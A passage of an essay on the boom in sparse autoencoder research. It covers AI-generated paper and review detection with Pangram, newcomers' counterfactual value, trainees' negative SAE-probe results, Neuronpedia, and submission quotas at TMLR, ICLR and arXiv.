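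Pangram seems to produce few false positives. NeurIPS tried it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed, and none scored 50 per cent or more. In a test on ten short passages, it flagged none of those that an AI model had only proofread or lightly edited. The exact scores are less reliable. With the usual passage length, 42.7 per cent of the 2026 position papers scored at least 90 per cent, but with passages of about 100 words only 12.7 per cent did. Even a score of 100 per cent doesn't mean that AI wrote every word, since a flagged passage can be partly human-written.

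Pangram also measures only the writing. A newcomer who ran careful experiments and asked a model to write them up could score 100 per cent. Someone who let an agent choose and run the experiments could still score zero by rewriting the paper by hand. So the workshop's figures don't show how much of the research AI did, or how many of the findings are wrong.

Reviewers used AI too. Pangram classed 17 per cent of the workshop's 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, whereas it classed almost every 2024 review as human-written. These scores are less precise than those for papers because reviews are short, often only a few passages. The problem isn't limited to interpretability, since Slashdot reports that Pangram classed 21 per cent of reviews at the ICLR 2026 conference as fully AI-generated. AI-written reviews also seem to rate AI-written papers more highly than human-written reviews do. For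 24 heavily AI-generated workshop papers that had both kinds of review, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average.

Newcomers add to the reviewing load but cannot share it equally, because people early in their careers may not recognise common mistakes in an experiment. ICLR found that about 20 per cent of its 2026 submissions had no author who qualified as a reviewer. The organisers rejected a quarter of these submissions without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the reviewing committee, though they described many of these submissions as excellent.

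The workshop's growth also brought in good papers. The workshop had room for about 200 posters, and its chairs added a virtual tier to avoid rejecting acceptable papers for lack of space. If their standards had not slipped, the workshop received more acceptable papers in 2026 than total submissions in 2024.

### What would newcomers have done instead?

Mentors' time was scarce as well. The median MATS trainee reported receiving two hours of it a week. At that rate, ten trainees would take up 200 hours of a mentor's time over ten weeks, or about five working weeks. Whether that was a loss depends on what the mentor and the trainees would otherwise have done.

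Suppose 100 newcomers each write an SAE paper worth 1 unit to AI safety research. Without the free tools, some would have done another interpretability project worth 1, some would have worked on a neglected question worth 3, and the rest would not have entered the field. The table shows how the tools' net effect depends on the size of each group.

| Similar project (worth 1) | Neglected question (worth 3) | Outside the field (worth 0) | Value without the tools | Net effect of the tools |
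|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | 10 people | 50 people | 70 | +30 |
| 40 people | 20 people | 40 people | 100 | 0 |
| 40 people | 30 people | 30 people | 130 | −30 |

Moving 20 people from the last group to the middle one turns a gain of 30 into a loss of 30, although the SAE papers are the same in every row.

Researchers could have chosen less crowded topics. By one count of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences, 657 were on interpretability, only 34 were on scheming and deception, and 9 were on control, which means limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do. But researchers on those topics may publish elsewhere, and a small number of papers doesn't prove that one more would be especially valuable.

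The evidence on what newcomers would otherwise have worked on is indirect. About a quarter of MATS trainees in winter 2023–24 expected they would otherwise have done alignment research alone, but the survey figures don't show which topics they would have chosen. Most authors of recent safety papers had no visible link to a safety organisation, so many might have worked on something outside safety, which would count in the tools' favour. But Nanda's later trainees took up other methods once Nanda recommended them, so earlier trainees might have done the same with different advice.

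MATS could investigate this by comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with an SAE mentor with those who narrowly missed one. If both groups later wrote SAE papers, the mentor probably changed few people's topics. If those who missed out mostly wrote about something else, independent experts could compare the value of the two groups' work.

### Newcomers who found against SAEs

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels led the study that tested SAE probes on 113 questions, working in Nanda's MATS stream. They used the free Gemma Scope SAEs and looked up latents on Neuronpedia, which is also free. They wanted SAEs to outperform other methods, and several times thought they had found an advantage, but it shrank or disappeared when they made a fairer comparison.

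In one case, SAE probes seemed to do better on very noisy data when the team compared the best test scores, which a real user would not have seen when choosing a method. When the team chose between methods using separate validation data, they could no longer reliably tell which would do better.

Combining information from all the tokens in a passage also helped the SAE probes, raising the share of questions on which they beat ordinary probes from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. When the team let them combine information too, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7 per cent. A trainee with two weeks to impress a mentor might well have skipped that second comparison and written a positive paper.

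Nanda suggested the check that showed ordinary probes could expose the same dataset faults as SAEs, such as sentences with the wrong grammar label. The trainees still found the job easier with SAEs because the latents already had dashboards.

Their work counts as a benefit of training newcomers, but besides accessible tools, it also needed an experienced mentor who knew which comparisons to ask for and trainees with time to make them. They had posted more favourable results a few months before the final paper. The lesson about strong baselines will be useful to them on any topic. Arthur Conmy's move from SAEs to practical interpretability is one example of skills carrying over, but we can't tell from individual careers how common such moves are.

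### Did cheap entry speed up the correction?

Anyone who can easily use a method can also easily test it, so free tools might shorten a fashion as well as start one. The earlier estimates for a small SAE project support this only in part. Between late 2023 and late 2024, the time needed for an unchecked result fell by nearly four-fifths, from 208 hours to 44. The time for a result with baselines and causal tests fell by two-thirds, from 248 hours to 84. The checks added 40 hours in both years, so their share of the work rose from 16 per cent to nearly half, and the temptation to skip them grew.

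The dates also suggest that a lack of tools was not the main obstacle. Joseph Bloom released free SAEs for GPT-2 small in February 2024, and linear probes were already familiar and took little compute. Somebody could have run a large comparison that spring for very little money, but the study of 113 questions came out only in early 2025. Google DeepMind's team didn't need anyone else's weights for its negative result on harmful requests.

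Newcomers' findings still seem to have mattered to that team, which changed its plans partly because of similar failures elsewhere, including in the trainees' study. Easy entry probably made the correction more convincing because more people could test SAEs in different ways, even if it didn't make the first doubts appear much sooner.

It is less clear that the correction reached later newcomers. Those who applied to Nanda heard about it in the February 2025 call for applicants. But MATS had only 120 trainees in summer 2026, the year the workshop received 801 submissions, so most newcomers must have learned about the field in other ways. Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey also included more SAE studies for 2026 than for 2025.

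SAE research could have kept growing even if people took the negative results seriously. Kantamneni and Engels's team thought it was reasonable for people with a promising direction to keep working on SAEs, and a newcomer might have read their paper and chosen a question about unknown concepts. A better measure would be the share of first-time authors who compare SAEs with a linear probe when they already know which concept they're looking for. If that share didn't rise after early 2025, the warning probably didn't reach many of the people who needed it.

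### Tools that outlived their first use

SAE tools are now useful to people who have no interest in SAEs themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a library that draws attribution graphs, which partly show the steps a model took to reach an output. Two trainees in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library. Neuronpedia hosts the graphs, and users can change a latent's activity to see whether the output changes as expected from the graph. The graphs for Gemma 2 use transcoders from DeepMind's Gemma Scope release, which also spared circuit researchers some of the work of training their own.

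Transcoders are close relatives of SAEs, but other examples stray further from the tools' original purpose. Neuronpedia now covers 8.6 million neurons in 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) in 37 models. It also hosts a tool that translates activations into plain English. If neurons prove as useful as SAE latents, researchers will be able to study them on the site that helped make SAEs popular.

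Neuronpedia is the clearest lasting benefit of the surge in SAE research, although somebody might have built a similar site for another method. It could also speed up the next surge, because it aims to make new methods available to everyone as soon as a research group releases them. Newcomers may then crowd into the next method before anyone has compared it with simple baselines.

### Limits on papers

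Limiting the number of papers per author would not have prevented most of the growth in workshop submissions, because it came from additional people submitting. If the workshop had allowed each person only one first-author paper in 2026, it would still have received more than 650 submissions, at least twice as many as in 2025.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) chose a subtler limit, designed to avoid punishing collaboration. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, gives every author an annual budget and charges less for papers with more authors. TMLR's budget is 2, and it set the charges so that someone could submit two papers a year alone or nine with eight co-authors each time. With those settings, a paper with a authors costs each of them

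1 / (1 + 2⁻ᵖ + 3⁻ᵖ + … + a⁻ᵖ), where p is about 0.54.

The danger is that people will add names to their papers to get a larger allowance. To measure this, Shah uses a model in which the lead author of a paper with *a* authors gets 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*) of the credit. The table applies both formulas to a lead author who submits as many papers as TMLR allows.

| Authors per paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year | Lead author's total credit |
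|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 3.2 |

If p were 1, adding names would never raise a lead author's total credit above 2. Shah warns that any value below 1 can remove this protection, and TMLR's more generous setting does. Adding names to get around the quota is still awkward, because each added author must have enough budget left. TMLR also doubles the budget for active reviewers and editors, which rewards them for sharing the work. The quota would hardly affect a newcomer with one SAE paper a year.

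ICLR's newer rules affect beginners more. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most 20 papers, and only one on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. Someone with two good first papers must therefore hold one back or find a qualified co-author, and ICLR admits that this may tempt senior researchers to sell or give away their names as co-authors. *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?* argues that these limits are too weak and that STOC's are better. STOC, a theory conference, allows five papers per author and requires a video. Submissions to ICLR rose despite the limits. In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) put the 2027 total at 60,000, about three times the previous year's, although it might have been higher without the limits.

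On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv introduced a limit of two submissions a month per person. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. According to Gault (2026), the chair of arXiv's advisory council blamed a fairly small group of authors for using up too much of moderators' time. The limit may restrain that group, but it still allows 24 papers a year. Large teams can also take turns submitting, as telescoper (2026) points out, because the limit applies only to the person who submits. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare, and that even rejected papers count towards it.

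An earlier arXiv rule probably mattered more to newcomers. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author. Before that, an academic email address was enough. Trainees can ask their mentors, but people working alone may struggle to find an endorser, even if their paper is good.

Blocking a whole topic would be cruder. Cohen (2026) describes how SocArXiv, a social science preprint server, turned away most papers about AI for about three months to reduce its moderators' workload. A similar pause on SAE papers would have reduced the number of papers, but it would also have shut out the trainees' negative results.

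### Changing what people write

The workshop's chairs suggest publishing the names behind all submissions, including rejected ones, after anonymous review. When they asked to show heavily AI-generated abstracts as examples, nearly all the authors refused, so authors evidently don't want to be associated with such work. But ICLR has long published the names on its rejected papers, and its submissions have still risen sharply. The policy could also discourage honest beginners, whose only public record may be one rejected paper.

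TMLR has tried asking authors to explain their own work. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the questions include what a symbol stands for and which part of the paper supports a claim in the abstract. A newcomer who did the research should find these easy, even if they had help with the prose, but somebody who merely submitted an agent's output might not. Unlike a quota, this tests whether the author learned anything, though it doesn't test whether the research question was worth asking.

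Mentors can influence a newcomer's choice of question before the newcomer has spent any time on it. But they reach only the people they supervise, and if they are wrong, they misdirect all of them. Shared baselines can reach more people. If an SAE library automatically trained a linear probe on the same examples and printed both scores, even people working alone would see the comparison. The baseline would have to be strong, though, because the ordinary probe that used only the last token would have made SAEs look good to everyone who used the library.

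Unlike restricting tools, paying for replication or work on harder questions would address newcomers' incentives. The small project estimated earlier takes about 56 hours in 2026. An experienced researcher paid $100 an hour could repeat it for about $5,600, so a funder could have twenty such projects checked for roughly $112,000. Many published studies would cost more to repeat, but a funder could start with the results that other researchers rely on most. It should agree to pay before anyone knows the answer, because otherwise a trainee would still have reason to stop at the first positive result.
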